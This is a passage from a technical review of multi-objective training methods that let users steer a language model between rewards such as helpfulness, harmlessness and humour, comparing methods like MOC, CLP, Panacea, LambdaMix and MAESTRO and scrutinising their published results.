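A better trade-off can come with a smaller change in behaviour, as one published example shows. A user asks how to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, P-MORL suggested inventing qualifications for a CV, while MO-ODPO advised against the idea and listed the risks. With a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness, P-MORL simply refused, while MO-ODPO refused and mentioned fines and imprisonment. Gupta and colleagues present MO-ODPO's answers as a good balance of the two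 objectives, and most developers would prefer them. P-MORL's behaviour changed more between the two settings, but a single example can't show whether that pattern is typical.

### Range takes longer to learn than quality

Gupta and colleagues also plotted the fronts of MO-ODPO and RiC after one, two and three passes through the summarisation data. After one pass, MO-ODPO already had higher rewards than RiC, but its eleven results were close together. Further training spread them out considerably. RiC's front was well spread early on but then stopped improving, which Gupta and colleagues suggest may be due to supervised fine-tuning. They saw a similar pattern on the dialogue task.

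MO-ODPO's slow start may come from how it labels pairs of responses. When one response scores higher on both objectives, it is labeled as preferred at every weighting, so the model learns to write better responses but not to use the weights. It learns to use the weights only from pairs in which each response is better on one objective. Such pairs may become a larger share once the model has stopped making errors that lower both scores. This is a guess, and Gupta and colleagues don't report how often the two rewards ranked the responses differently as training went on.

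RiC's early spread also makes sense, because its training data contain responses with many different scores, each labelled with those scores. The model therefore sees the whole range from the beginning, but little in its training then pushes it to produce better responses than the best ones in that data.

A developer who stopped MO-ODPO after one pass would halve the training compute and still see good average rewards, but users would get much less control. The developer should therefore check the range of results, not just the average, before stopping. That range also depends on which weightings the developer samples during training, and Gupta and colleagues tuned the sampling separately for each task. They warn that even with good training, weights in a prompt can guide a model's responses but can't guarantee them.

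### Tying the result to the request

Multi-Objective Control (MOC), which He and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in March 2026, adds a direct penalty for results that don't match the request. The model reads the weights in its prompt and learns by PPO. The training objective has two parts:

c₁ · (w·J) − c₂ · max(0, MSE(R, w) − φ)

Here w·J is the usual weighted objective, R is the list of average rewards after rescaling, and MSE is the mean squared difference between those rewards and the weights. The penalty applies only when the difference exceeds a tolerance φ, which He and colleagues set to 0.1. The coefficients c₁ and c₂ sum to 1, and the algorithm recalculates them during training to look for an update that improves both parts. An exact calculation would need a separate gradient for every objective. MOC uses an approximation instead, so a training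 run takes about as much compute as ordinary RLHF with one reward.

The penalty gives the numbers in the prompt yet another meaning, as each goal's share of the final result. In the fisherman game, the player has 200 turns to fish or gather wood, and each turn has a 50% chance of producing one item, so he collects about 100 items. With a weight of 0.6 on wood, the weighted sum is highest if he spends every turn gathering wood, for a score of 0.6 × 100 = 60. MOC aims for 60 pieces of wood and 40 fish, which scores only 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52. He et al. count it as a failure of ordinary training that one goal dominated the results, but that is the correct way to maximize a weighted sum here. MOC does better if the user meant the weights as shares. A single MOC model produced results near the requested shares for all the tested weightings, and those results were also on the Pareto front.

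For language models, the comparison between rewards and weights is less natural. He et al. rescale each reward so that an average response scores 1 and each standard deviation adds or subtracts 0.5. If a user weights two objectives equally, the penalty's target for each is 0.5, which is one standard deviation below average. For weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the targets are 0.4 and 1.6 standard deviations below average. The penalty therefore pushes ordinary scores down, most strongly on the objective the user cares about least. This separates the results for different weightings, but the method relies on the weighted objective to keep the responses good.

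In the main experiment, He and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with adapters. They measured control with Kendall's tau, which is based on whether the results for each pair of weightings are in the requested order. It is 1 if every pair is in the right order and about 0 if the order is random. They also report the mean distance between results. In the table, the first number in each cell is for humour and helpfulness, and the second is for harmlessness and helpfulness.

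| Method | Weightings tested | Kendall's tau | Hypervolume | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 11 | 1.00, 1.00 | 14.2, 10.2 | 1.44, 1.60 |
| RiC | 11 | 0.78, 0.91 | 6.7, 9.3 | 1.26, 1.36 |
| Separate MORLHF models | 5 | 1.00, 1.00 | 6.8, 9.0 | 1.06, 1.11 |
| Rewarded Soups | 11 | 1.00, 0.96 | 6.1, 8.9 | 1.01, 1.02 |

He et al. write that MOC significantly outperforms all the baselines on Kendall's tau, but the table supports this only for RiC. The separately trained models' results were also in perfect order, and the soups had one pair out of 55 in the wrong order on one of the two tasks. Tau also doesn't measure distance, so eleven nearly identical results would score 1 if they were in the right order. The mean distance is better evidence that MOC gave users more range.

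MOC's hypervolume for humour and helpfulness is more than twice that of the separate models. This is surprising because each separate model was trained for exactly the weighting it served, so a single shared model shouldn't beat them by that much if all of them trained well. The separate models cover fewer weightings, which lowers their hypervolume a little, but Rewarded Soups had eleven weightings and did no better. Some of the gap may come from how well the baselines were tuned. The MODPO baseline has a hypervolume of 3.7 on harmlessness and helpfulness, but He and colleagues trained it only at even weights, so that comparison is between a single result and a whole front.

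An ablation on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 gives a cleaner test of the penalty:

| Training objective | Kendall's tau | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 0.96 | 10.9 |
| Weighted reward only | 0.56 | 6.3 |
| Penalty only | 0.02 | 1.9 |

With the weighted reward alone, 12 of the 55 pairs were in the wrong order, even though the weights were still in the model's prompt. With the penalty alone, the order was random and the responses were poor. Adding the penalty to the weighted reward improved both control and quality in this setup. The penalty may not always be necessary, since Lee and colleagues trained their prompted model on the weighted reward without one and instead adapted which weightings they used in training.

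### Weightings the model has not seen

In principle, a prompt can contain any weighting, including ones absent from training. He and colleagues tested this by drawing four random sets of weightings for each pair of objectives. MOC kept a perfect order (a tau of 1) in all eight sets, while RiC's tau ranged from 0.6 to 1. MOC also had the higher hypervolume each time, though its smallest lead for humour and helpfulness was only 17.0 to 16.7.

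This result is encouraging, but the test was not hard. MOC trained on weightings from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so every new weighting was within 0.05 of a trained one. He and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures interpolation between trained weightings. It doesn't show how well the model would steer if the developer trained it on only three or four weightings, or left out one end of the range.

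Control was weaker with three objectives. He et al. tested harmlessness, helpfulness and humour at 11 weightings and calculated tau for each objective separately. MOC averaged 0.66 and RiC 0.33. MOC was best on harmlessness (0.83) and worst on helpfulness (0.51). These figures aren't directly comparable to the ones for two objectives, because the best helpfulness score, for example, also depends on how the remaining weight is divided between the other two objectives. Even a perfect optimiser might therefore not reach 1. Still, a user who raised one weight couldn't rely on getting more of that quality. MOC's responses covered a much larger range of trade-offs than RiC's, with a hypervolume of 50.3 compared with 27.6.

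### Conditioning from the start of pretraining

All these methods add control to a model that has already learned to write. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead build control in during pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. They argue that prompts are a weak place for controls because the instructions share the prompt with everything else the model reads. An ordinary model infers what kind of text should come next from the text so far, so anyone who adds to the prompt can shift that inference.

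Castillo and colleagues therefore gave their model a separate input for control. They split the training documents into segments of roughly 256 tokens and labeled each segment with the concepts it contains. The labels come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. From about 65,000 features, they removed the poor ones and grouped the rest into 844 units. One network takes as input a sample of the units labeled present or absent in a segment. A second network generates the text and can use the first network's output, but nothing in the text it processes or generates can change that output.

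The labels describe the segment that the model is about to predict, so they contain information that the preceding text doesn't. The model learns to use them because they make its predictions more accurate. Castillo and colleagues make the labels more useful by splicing documents together, so that the preceding text is less reliable for predicting what comes next. The model also learns to predict the labels for the next segment, so it can run without a user setting them. To steer it, the user supplies a description of a concept or some examples, and the system blends the resulting labels with the model's own predictions.

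This kind of steering controls whether a concept appears in the text, not how much weight each reward gets, so the results are only limited evidence about steering between objectives. Castillo and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 500 billion tokens, made by repeating a set of 54 billion. They compared it with Pythia, an open model of similar size, in a test where a language model judged how strongly a requested concept appeared. They also fine-tuned two versions of Pythia on conversations that demonstrated steering, one with the concept in the prompt as an instruction and one with SteerLM-style levels for the 844 units.

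The new model steered more strongly than the SteerLM-style version but less strongly than the one with plain instructions, though Castillo and colleagues think the comparison favoured the plain-instruction model. The new model was better at keeping to the requested concept when an adversary added text to the prompt to undo the steering. In a smaller experiment, with 400-million-parameter models trained on the same data with the same recipe, the separate control input gave stronger or more fluent steering than the baselines.

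The 3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the fine-tuned Pythia on most of the knowledge and reasoning tests, for example 35% against 39% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Castillo and colleagues attribute this to the repeated data, which they used to reduce the compute needed for labelling. With repetition, labelling took 5–10% of the compute budget, while labelling enough text for a single pass would take about half as much compute as the pretraining itself. Only developers training a model from scratch can use this method. For those who already have a good model and mainly want stronger steering, fine-tuning with plain instructions did better in this comparison and avoids a new pretraining run.

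## Does steering through the model's parameters work better?

With parameter conditioning, the developer uses the weighting to calculate some of the model's parameters before it generates anything, so the model doesn't have to learn to follow numbers given as text. Rewarded Soups also works this way, but it averages models that were trained separately. The three methods compared here, CLP, Panacea and LambdaMix, train all the parts together under many weightings, so each mixture learns from the responses it generates.

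### Conditional Language Policy

Google researchers developed Conditional Language Policy (CLP) in 2024. Wang and colleagues give each objective its own copy of some of the model's parameters, while all the objectives share the rest. Every copy starts out identical to the starting model. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a weighting at random, along with a batch of prompts.
2. Average the copies using the weighting, and combine the result with the shared parameters to get a complete model.
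3. Generate a response to each prompt with this model.
4. Score the responses on every objective, add up the scores using the same weighting, and subtract the KL penalty.
5. Update the copies and the shared parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable.

To serve a user, the developer averages the copies once, using that user's weighting. Generating a reply then takes the same compute as with an ordinary model.

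In step 5, every copy gets the same gradient multiplied by the weight on that copy's objective. With 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on harmlessness, the helpfulness copy's gradient is nine times as large as the harmlessness copy's, but both point in the same direction and reflect the full weighted score. The copies diverge because each learns most from the steps in which its own objective has a high weight.

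In the two-parameter example used earlier for Bone Soup, joint training improves the even mixture but worsens the models for people who care about only one reward. The best models for the two rewards are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and their plain average scores 0.9 below the best possible at even weights. Joint training instead chooses the two points so that their mixtures score as well as possible on average over all weightings. This moves the points to about (1, 0.27) and (3, −1.18), and the even mixture is then only 0.05 short of the best. But someone who cares only about the first reward now gets a model 0.53 short of the best, and someone who cares only about the second gets one 0.13 short.

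CLP showed the same pattern against the soup in the earlier summarisation test with three rewards. CLP trained for 30,000 steps and each of the soup's single-objective models for only 10,000, so a smaller training budget doesn't explain why CLP did worse at the ends.

### How much of the model has to change?

Wang and colleagues tested three versions of CLP. The full version copies every parameter, so a model with three objectives is three times its original size. The attention-only version copies just the attention layers, which let the model relate words to each other, and adds about 20% as much memory as the full version does.

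The version that uses the fewest resources copies only the final linear layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next word. Averaging these layers therefore mixes predictions, as multi-objective decoding does. The drawback is that the rest of the network is the same for every weighting, so it computes the same features for the hunter and the teacher. Their replies can differ only in how the final layer turns those features into words.

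Most of the tests used a T5 model with 220 million parameters, tiny by current standards, to summarise BBC news articles. The full and attention-only versions produced wide, evenly spaced fronts. The final-layer version's results bunched together, much as the prompted model's did.

In one published example, the article is about a radio presenter named Cash celebrating 50 years in broadcasting. The two rewards are again support from the article and word overlap with a reference summary. With most of the weight on support, full CLP produced "A radio DJ has marked the 50th anniversary of his first broadcast." With most of the weight on overlap, it added that he was called Kenny and that his first show was on Radio London. Both details are wrong, since Kenny was a colleague and Cash played his first record in Canada. Shifting the weight toward overlap thus made the summary more specific but riskier,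 which is the trade-off between the two rewards. The final-layer version, by contrast, produced the same sentence at all three weightings tested.

The versions that condition more of the network also did better when Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared the summaries. The full version's win rate was 11.6 percentage points above the prompted model's and 4.9 points above the soup's. The attention-only version led by more, 16.5 and 9.5 points, so copying the whole model brought no visible benefit here. The final-layer version did about as well as the prompted model and slightly worse than the soup.

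### Training time and model size

Parameter conditioning had its clearest advantage early in training. The full and attention-only versions of CLP were already steerable after 10,000 steps, while the prompted model took around 60,000. Even after 90,000 steps, three times the usual number, the prompted model was less steerable than full CLP.

This makes sense because the copies in CLP begin to separate as soon as they receive different gradients, and any difference between them immediately makes the output depend on the weighting. A prompted model first has to learn that a few numbers in its input should change its summary. To make this easier, Wang and colleagues wrote each weight five times in a row. This helped, but adding more repetitions didn't always help further.

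The prompted model also depended much more on size. It collapsed to a single point at 60 million parameters but had a far better spread at 770 million. CLP's full and attention-only versions were steerable at both sizes. In a larger test, a 3-billion-parameter T5 model summarised Reddit posts, and two 11-billion-parameter reward models scored the summaries. The full and attention-only versions still had mostly better fronts than the soup and the prompted model, and the final-layer version still collapsed into a small region.

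These tests are now mainly of historical interest. A 60-million-parameter model can hardly follow any instruction, so it isn't surprising that it failed to follow the reward weights in its prompt, and the improvement at 770 million suggests that the gap might narrow on a modern model. Gupta and colleagues later got evenly spaced results from a prompted PaLM 2 model by changing only the training algorithm. The two approaches can also be combined. Adding the reward weights to full CLP's prompt slightly improved its steerability on one pair of rewards and made little difference on the other.

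CLP can also make the strength of the KL penalty adjustable if the developer mixes some of the starting model back in during step 2. Suppose α weights the KL term and 1 − α weights the reward. To serve a request for α = 0.02, a model trained down to α = 0.01 must take about half of its conditioned parameters from the starting model. CLP traded reward against closeness to the starting model about as well as a method that mixes the predictions of two models, and it generated text about twice as fast.

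### Panacea: putting the weighting inside an adapter

Copying even the attention layers is expensive for a model with billions of parameters. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, gave each objective a much smaller part of its own. They start from a low-rank adapter written as a sum of terms. Each term is the product of two vectors, multiplied by a number called a singular value that sets its strength. With k shared terms and two objectives, a weight matrix becomes

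W = W₀ + σ₁·u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ_k·u_k·v_kᵀ + s·w₁·p₁q₁ᵀ + s·w₂·p₂q₂ᵀ

The first k strengths σ are trained parameters and are the same for every user. The last two strengths are the user's weights, multiplied by a trained factor s. For the hunter, the helpfulness term has strength 0.9s and the harmlessness term has strength 0.1s. The factor is necessary because the trained strengths were typically between 0.00001 and 0.01, so unscaled weights would have been far larger. Each weight matrix has its own s, since the right scale varies between matrices.

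Wang and colleagues point out that this is a special case of CLP in which each objective's copy is reduced to a single pair of vectors. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that is 8,192 numbers per objective, compared with 16.8 million in full CLP. Training is also similar to CLP's. For each batch, Zhong and colleagues draw a random weighting, insert it into every adapter, and train the resulting model on the objectives combined using that weighting. The objectives can come from RLHF, DPO or supervised fine-tuning, and can be combined by a weighted sum or Tchebycheff scalarisation.

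It isn't obvious that one pair of vectors per objective is enough. Zhong and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that a few terms can have a large effect. They found that an adapter with only four terms performed about as well as fine-tuning all the parameters of Alpaca-7B. They also prove that Panacea recovers the whole Pareto front, but the proof assumes that the model can reach the best possible combined score at every weighting. They consider this assumption easy to satisfy, but it is a strong one because it presupposes that such a small change to the parameters can produce the best model at every weighting, which is the main thing a developer would want to know.

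In the Panacea paper's experiments, which used up to ten objectives, the method consistently beat the baselines and produced convex, evenly spread Pareto fronts. The paper reports improvements of up to an order of magnitude on some metrics and no sign that performance levelled off at ten objectives. Few other methods have been tested with more than three.

Tests by other teams were less favourable. Lee and colleagues trained Panacea and their own prompt-conditioned model on Llama 2 7B and compared them on two assistant datasets. The prompted model had the better front across the whole range of weightings. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that conditioning through parameters is always better, but the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to prompting, because the two models also trained on different weightings. The prompted model was trained more on the weightings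 it handled worst, while Panacea's weightings came from a fixed distribution. Lee and colleagues describe their method as complementary to changes in what a single model can represent.

### LambdaMix: one adapter per objective

LambdaMix, from Karouzos and Aletras, gives each objective more parameters than Panacea does but far fewer than CLP. Its structure comes from *Pareto Low-Rank Adapters* (Dimitriadis, Frossard and Fleuret, 2024), which built models that perform several supervised tasks at once. An earlier method kept a full copy of the network for each task, like the full version of CLP. *Pareto Low-Rank Adapters* replaced each copy with a low-rank adapter. On CityScapes, a benchmark of street scenes, the adapters added 4.2% to the memory that an ordinary multi-task model needs, and the copies added about 24 times as much.

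They trained the main network along with the adapters, so that it would learn whatever the tasks had in common. LambdaMix instead freezes a finished language model and trains only the adapters. If λ is the requested weighting, each adapted weight matrix is

W(λ) = W₀ + (α/r) · (λ₁·B₁A₁ + λ₂·B₂A₂ + …)

Here B₁A₁ is the adapter for the first objective, r is the rank of each adapter, and α is a fixed scaling constant, unrelated to the α in CLP's penalty. The experiments used r = 8, so each objective's adapter has about 65,000 parameters for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

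LambdaMix trains with a form of group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares responses to the same prompt with each other and so doesn't need a value function. For each prompt, the model mixed with λ generates eight responses, each scored on every objective. LambdaMix standardises each objective's scores across the eight responses, adds them up with λ as the weights, and makes responses with above-average totals more probable. As in CLP, the same weighting sets both the mixture that generates the responses and the reward used to score them. Training starts at even weights and gradually moves toward the extremes, a schedule also taken from Dimitriadis and colleagues.

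Standardising the scores also changes what the weights mean. If all eight responses are almost equally harmless, tiny differences in harmlessness count as much as large differences in helpfulness. Karouzos and Aletras acknowledge that LambdaMix therefore doesn't necessarily maximise a fixed weighted sum of the original scores. Standardisation raised hypervolume on all four models in the helpfulness and harmlessness task. In the task that combined maths problems with formatting instructions, where both scores already ran from 0 to 1, it raised hypervolume on two models and lowered it on the other two.

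### LambdaMix against prompting and HoE

The table shows results for helpfulness and harmlessness. HoE is the method from earlier that routes among separately trained adapters.

| Model | Helpfulness span: LambdaMix | Prompting | HoE | Hypervolume: LambdaMix | Prompting | HoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.787 | 0.476 | 1.041 | 0.791 | 0.747 | 0.758 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.931 | 0.300 | 0.823 | 0.874 | 0.776 | 0.760 |
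| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.108 | 0.418 | 0.784 | 0.855 | 0.796 | 0.766 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 3.743 | 0.432 | 6.110 | 0.763 | 0.440 | 0.784 |

On Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix's helpfulness span was more than six times that of the prompted model. At even weights it also scored higher on both helpfulness (5.59 against 5.38) and harmlessness (8.49 against 8.16), so the extra range didn't come from making its responses worse. Over eleven weightings, its scores moved as requested except for one small reversal in helpfulness. The gap in span between the two methods was smaller for harmlessness on the largest model, at 1.68 for LambdaMix and 1.21 for prompting. That fits the T5 finding that larger models respond better to weights in a prompt.

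This control applies to average scores, and a single response may not follow the same pattern. In one published example, a user asked for marketing techniques that manipulate consumers. With all the weight on harmlessness, the Qwen3.5-9B version of LambdaMix declined and offered ethical strategies instead. At even weights it explained how sellers use scarcity, and with all the weight on helpfulness it explained misleading "original" prices. Across these three answers, the helpfulness score rose from 4.7 to 5.7 to 8.0, while the harmlessness score fell from 10.6 to 5.8, then rose to 7.8. The answer at even weights was therefore worse on both scores than the answer with all the weight on helpfulness.

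LambdaMix had less of an advantage in range over separately trained adapters on the other two tasks. On the maths task with Qwen3.5-9B, five separate models had the same range as LambdaMix on accuracy (0.29) and a wider range on instruction-following (0.20 against 0.11). LambdaMix's scores were better overall, with a hypervolume of 0.81 against 0.69. When the same model rewrote comments to hide personal details, averaging two single-objective adapters gave almost the same range as the best version of LambdaMix, with a hypervolume of 0.419 against LambdaMix's 0.438. The version of LambdaMix with standardised scores did worse than both, at 0.386.

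HoE also beat LambdaMix on the maths task with Olmo 3 7B, with a hypervolume of 0.558 against 0.529 and wider spans. The LambdaMix paper's abstract claims higher hypervolume than every conditioned and merging baseline on all four models. This is true only because the paper counts HoE as a routing method instead of a merging one.

The Olmo figures for helpfulness and harmlessness are also hard to reconcile. HoE and the merging methods all use the same two adapters, one trained only for helpfulness and one only for harmlessness. When Karouzos and Aletras averaged the two in different proportions, helpfulness rose steadily across the range, by 2.95 points in total. Their set of five separately trained models should contain the same two adapters, yet helpfulness varied by only 0.53 points across the set. One of these results must come from different adapters or a different setup, so HoE's lead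 on this task is uncertain.

### What makes the adapters steerable?

To find out which part of LambdaMix matters, Karouzos and Aletras trained three altered versions on Qwen3.5-9B with the same adapters, starting values, data and training budget. The first varied the adapter mixture during training but always scored responses with even reward weights. The second varied the reward weights but always generated responses with an even mixture. The third kept both fixed. They tested every version at the same eleven mixtures.

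| What varied during training | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture and reward weights together | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Mixture only | 0.814 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Reward weights only | 0.796 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.820 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Fixing either the mixture or the reward weights removed more than 90% of the range. If only the mixture varies, training pushes every mixture toward the same balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, so a well-trained model would behave the same at any mixture. If only the reward weights vary, both adapters always have the same weight in the mixture, and nothing connects one with helpfulness and the other with harmlessness. The ablation confirms that separate adapters don't make a model steerable unless training links each one to its objective. It doesn't test whether adapters make that link better than a prompt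 does.

The version with nothing varied also gives a rough idea of how much steerability lowers scores. It was trained only for even weights, and at those weights it averaged at least 7.16 across the two objectives, slightly better than LambdaMix's 7.04. The 7.16 is a lower limit worked out from the version's published hypervolume, which can't exceed the product of its best rescaled scores on the two objectives. The limit applies at even weights because the version's scores hardly moved. A difference in this direction is expected, but this one is small enough to be chance.

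That same version can't be steered, but its hypervolume of 0.820 is higher than that of the prompted model (0.776), HoE (0.760) and the five separate models (0.741). Almost half of LambdaMix's lead over the prompted model in hypervolume therefore doesn't come from varying the weighting. Two adapters have more parameters than one, which may explain some of that portion.

The adapters' starting values may matter more. LambdaMix starts each matrix A with random entries of up to 0.35 in size. The adapter library that Karouzos and Aletras used has a default limit of about 0.016 for a layer with 4,096 inputs. Because B starts at zero, the first updates change the model in proportion to the size of A. All the online training runs used 500 updates at the same very low learning rate, so a baseline with the default starting values would have changed much less than LambdaMix. The results for Panacea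 fit this explanation. The version in this comparison started with similarly small values, and its hypervolume ended at 0.691, compared with 0.685 for the untrained model. It had learned almost nothing, so its narrow helpfulness span of 0.156 is weak evidence about Panacea's design.

Weak training would especially reduce a prompted model's range, since on T5 a prompted model needed about six times as many steps as CLP to become steerable. The prompted model's span of 0.300 on Qwen3.5-9B may therefore reflect weak training as well as a limit of prompting. Retraining it at several higher learning rates and keeping the best result would show how much of the gap remains.

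## Why do single models collapse to a narrow range of behaviour?

Weak training can leave a single model barely responsive to the requested weighting. A bad choice of training weightings can also make a model collapse in one of two ways. It may behave the same at every weighting, so the hunter and the teacher both get the list with advice about licences, or it may learn only the extremes, so someone who wants a balance gets either the plain list or the refusal. Gupta and colleagues saw both kinds of collapse with the same prompt-conditioned method, on two different tasks.

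### How an average hides both failures

A developer who trains one model for all weightings usually maximises its average weighted score

E[w·J(w)]

where J(w) is again the list of mean scores the model gets when the user requests w. The average is over weightings drawn at random from a distribution that the developer picks before training. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. In its symmetric form, a single number called the concentration controls its shape. With two objectives and a concentration of a, the probability density at a first weight of v is proportional to (v(1 − v))^(a−1). At a = 1, every weight is equally likely. Lower concentrations favour the ends and higher ones favour the middle.

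| Concentration | Chance that the first weight is between 0.4 and 0.6 | Chance that it is within 0.1 of an end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 41% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 47% | 0.2% |

With a concentration of 5, only about 18 training examples in 10,000 put at least 90% of the weight on one objective.

In the hunting example, the list with advice scores 7 at every weighting. The plain list and the refusal score 9 at opposite extremes of the weighting, and each scores much less at the other extreme. To show the effect on training, the next table gives the average weighted score of three possible models, ignoring the KL penalty.

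| Model's behaviour | Concentration 0.5 | Concentration 1 | Concentration 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the best reply for each weighting | 7.94 | 7.58 | 7.08 |
| Gives only the plain list or the refusal, whichever scores higher | 7.75 | 7.29 | 6.45 |
| Always gives the list with advice | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

The fully steerable model has the highest average under all three distributions. But at a concentration of 5, it beats the model that always gives the same reply by only 0.08 points, and at 0.5 it beats the model with two replies by only 0.19. Training estimates these differences from noisy samples, so it can easily stall before it gains the last fraction of a point. A model stuck on the compromise needs more training near the ends, while one that has learned only the extremes needs more in the middle.

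Limited capacity adds to the problem, because a change that improves the replies for some weightings may worsen them for others. Lee and colleagues give the example of a change that raises the weighted score by 1 point at 90% of weightings and lowers it by 1 point at the other 10%. The average rises by 0.8 points, so training on the average favours this change, even if that 10% already had the lowest scores.

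### What changing the concentration did

Gupta and colleagues varied the concentration for MO-ODPO, their method of training a prompted model with DPO on its own responses. On helpful and harmless dialogue, a low concentration produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two, and a higher one made it more steerable. On Reddit summaries, a high concentration instead reduced steerability until the responses clustered around a single point on the Pareto front. The best values were 1.0 for dialogue and 0.7 for summaries.

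One possible reason is that a chat model can already refuse or answer fully, so it mainly needs training on balanced replies, while a summariser can easily write a middling summary and may need more training at the extremes. This explanation is a guess, and a developer can't reliably tell in advance which kind of task they have. A suitable distribution easily avoids collapse, as Gupta and colleagues conclude, but the developer has to find it first, and each value they try takes another training run.

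Wang and colleagues tested concentrations of 0.3, 0.5 and 1 on Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter model. They call the 0.3 distribution the narrowest, a label that is easy to misread because this distribution puts about 57% of the weights within 0.1 of an end. Sampling this way sometimes widened the range of results but slightly reduced quality. Wang and colleagues warn that high concentrations easily cause collapse, and they recommend 1 as a default.

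The choice of sampling concentration mattered much less for CLP, which mixes parameters, than for prompting. On BBC news articles, CLP's fronts were broadly similar at concentrations of 0.3 and 1, while the prompted model's front changed considerably. A developer who conditions a model through its parameters therefore has less need to tune the sampling.

Lee and colleagues compared concentrations of 0.5, 1 and 5 for a prompted model on HH-RLHF, the same Anthropic dialogue data that Gupta and colleagues used. A concentration of 5 gave the best front for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness, where the front collapsed and lowering the concentration to 0.5 restored it. The data and model were the same, so the best distribution depends on the objectives. For harmlessness and helpfulness, both teams found that sampling mostly near the ends works badly, even though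 they used different models and training algorithms.

### Training against an adversary

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues proposed a method called MAESTRO, which changes the distribution during training instead of fixing it in advance. They add an adversary that shifts the sampling toward the weightings with the lowest scores, while the model trains to raise its scores on whatever the adversary samples. The objective is

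max over θ of min over a of E[w·J(w)], with w drawn from Dirichlet(a)

Here θ is the model's parameters and a is a list with one concentration per objective, each between 0.001 and 100. Separate concentrations let the adversary favour one objective as well as the middle or the ends of the weight range. The upper limit stops it from picking the single worst weighting, which would make training concentrate on that weighting and jump whenever another became worse. With two objectives and both concentrations at 100, the first weight still varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.035.

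Lee and colleagues train the model as follows:

1. Set every concentration to 1, so that all weightings are equally likely.
2. Draw eight prompts, each with its own weighting, and have the current model respond to them.
3. Compare each response's scores with those of the other seven, converting them to values between 0 and 1. Add up these values using the response's own weighting to get its payoff.
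4. Adjust the concentrations to make weightings with low payoffs more likely.
5. Draw 64 prompts with weightings from the new distribution, and update the model by PPO using the ordinary weighted reward. Then return to step 2.

In step 4, the concentration for objective i changes by the rule

a_i ← a_i · exp(−η · average of (R − R̄) · log w_i)

where R is a response's payoff, R̄ is the average payoff in the batch, w_i is the response's weight on objective i, and η is 0.1 for two objectives. (The published formula has further terms, but they cancel because the payoffs are measured from the batch average.) Suppose a batch has three responses, with first weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The middle one has a payoff 0.2 below average and the others are each 0.1 above. Both concentrations then rise by about 0.3%, which makes balanced weightings slightly more likely. At that rate, they would need about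 470 steps to go from 1 to 5, roughly the length of a whole training run on BeaverTails.

The method's theory is weaker than the name "minimax" suggests. In the hunting example, the fully steerable model and the model that always gives the list with advice both have a lowest weighted score of 7, so the minimax objective doesn't distinguish between them. It does penalise a model that gives only the extremes, whose score falls to about 5.6 at its worst weighting. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a minimax solution need not be Pareto-optimal at every weighting. They also describe the adversary's update as a heuristic, because the payoffs in step 3 aren't the exact quantity in the objective.

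A low score also doesn't show that the model could do better. Even a perfect model usually scores lower when the weights are balanced, so the adversary may keep sampling balanced weightings after the model has nothing left to learn from them. The adversary could avoid this by targeting the gap between the model's score and the best achievable score, but the developer would have to know the best achievable score for every weighting.

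### How well MAESTRO worked

Lee and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on BeaverTails with each method, using five random seeds. In the table, the first number in each cell is for harmlessness and helpfulness, and the second is for humour and helpfulness.

| Method | Hypervolume | Mean weighted score | Worst weighted score | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.6, 8.9 | 1.32, 1.51 | 0.76, 1.08 | 1.16, 1.11 |
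| Bone Soups | 9.5, 7.0 | 1.12, 1.23 | 0.41, 0.67 | 2.00, 1.82 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.8, 5.5 | 0.98, 1.00 | 0.29, 0.35 | 2.03, 2.00 |
| Panacea | 7.7, 4.5 | 0.77, 0.77 | 0.32, 0.20 | 1.25, 1.35 |
| RiC | 6.6, 4.5 | 0.83, 0.90 | 0.02, −0.05 | 2.16, 2.31 |

MAESTRO's lead is large compared with the variation between seeds, and it is largest at the worst-served weighting, as one would hope from its design. However, its best scores are lower than those of both soups for harmlessness and helpfulness and for humour and helpfulness. For the first pair, adding the gap in the table to the worst score gives a best score of 1.92 for MAESTRO, 2.33 for Rewarded Soups and 2.41 for Bone Soups. The best-served weighting is probably at or near one end of the range, so this looks like the same loss at the extremes as with CLP and MO-ODPO.

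On Reddit summaries, MAESTRO and Bone Soups nearly tied on hypervolume (1.478 and 1.470), and MAESTRO came third on mean weighted score. Lee and colleagues also ran Bone Soups without its extrapolation step, because the released code tunes that step on data that overlaps the training set. With all three assistant objectives, MAESTRO covered a wider region than the other methods plotted, the soups and RiC.

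The eleven separately trained MORLHF models don't appear in the table, so the claim that MAESTRO matches or exceeds them rests on plotted fronts. As with MOC, a lead over the separate models would be surprising. One possible explanation for such a lead is that MAESTRO's prompt describes each objective in words, which gives the model extra guidance from the start. When Lee and colleagues removed these descriptions and left only the percentages, the front lost coverage at the extremes.

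Their other tests help to show what matters:

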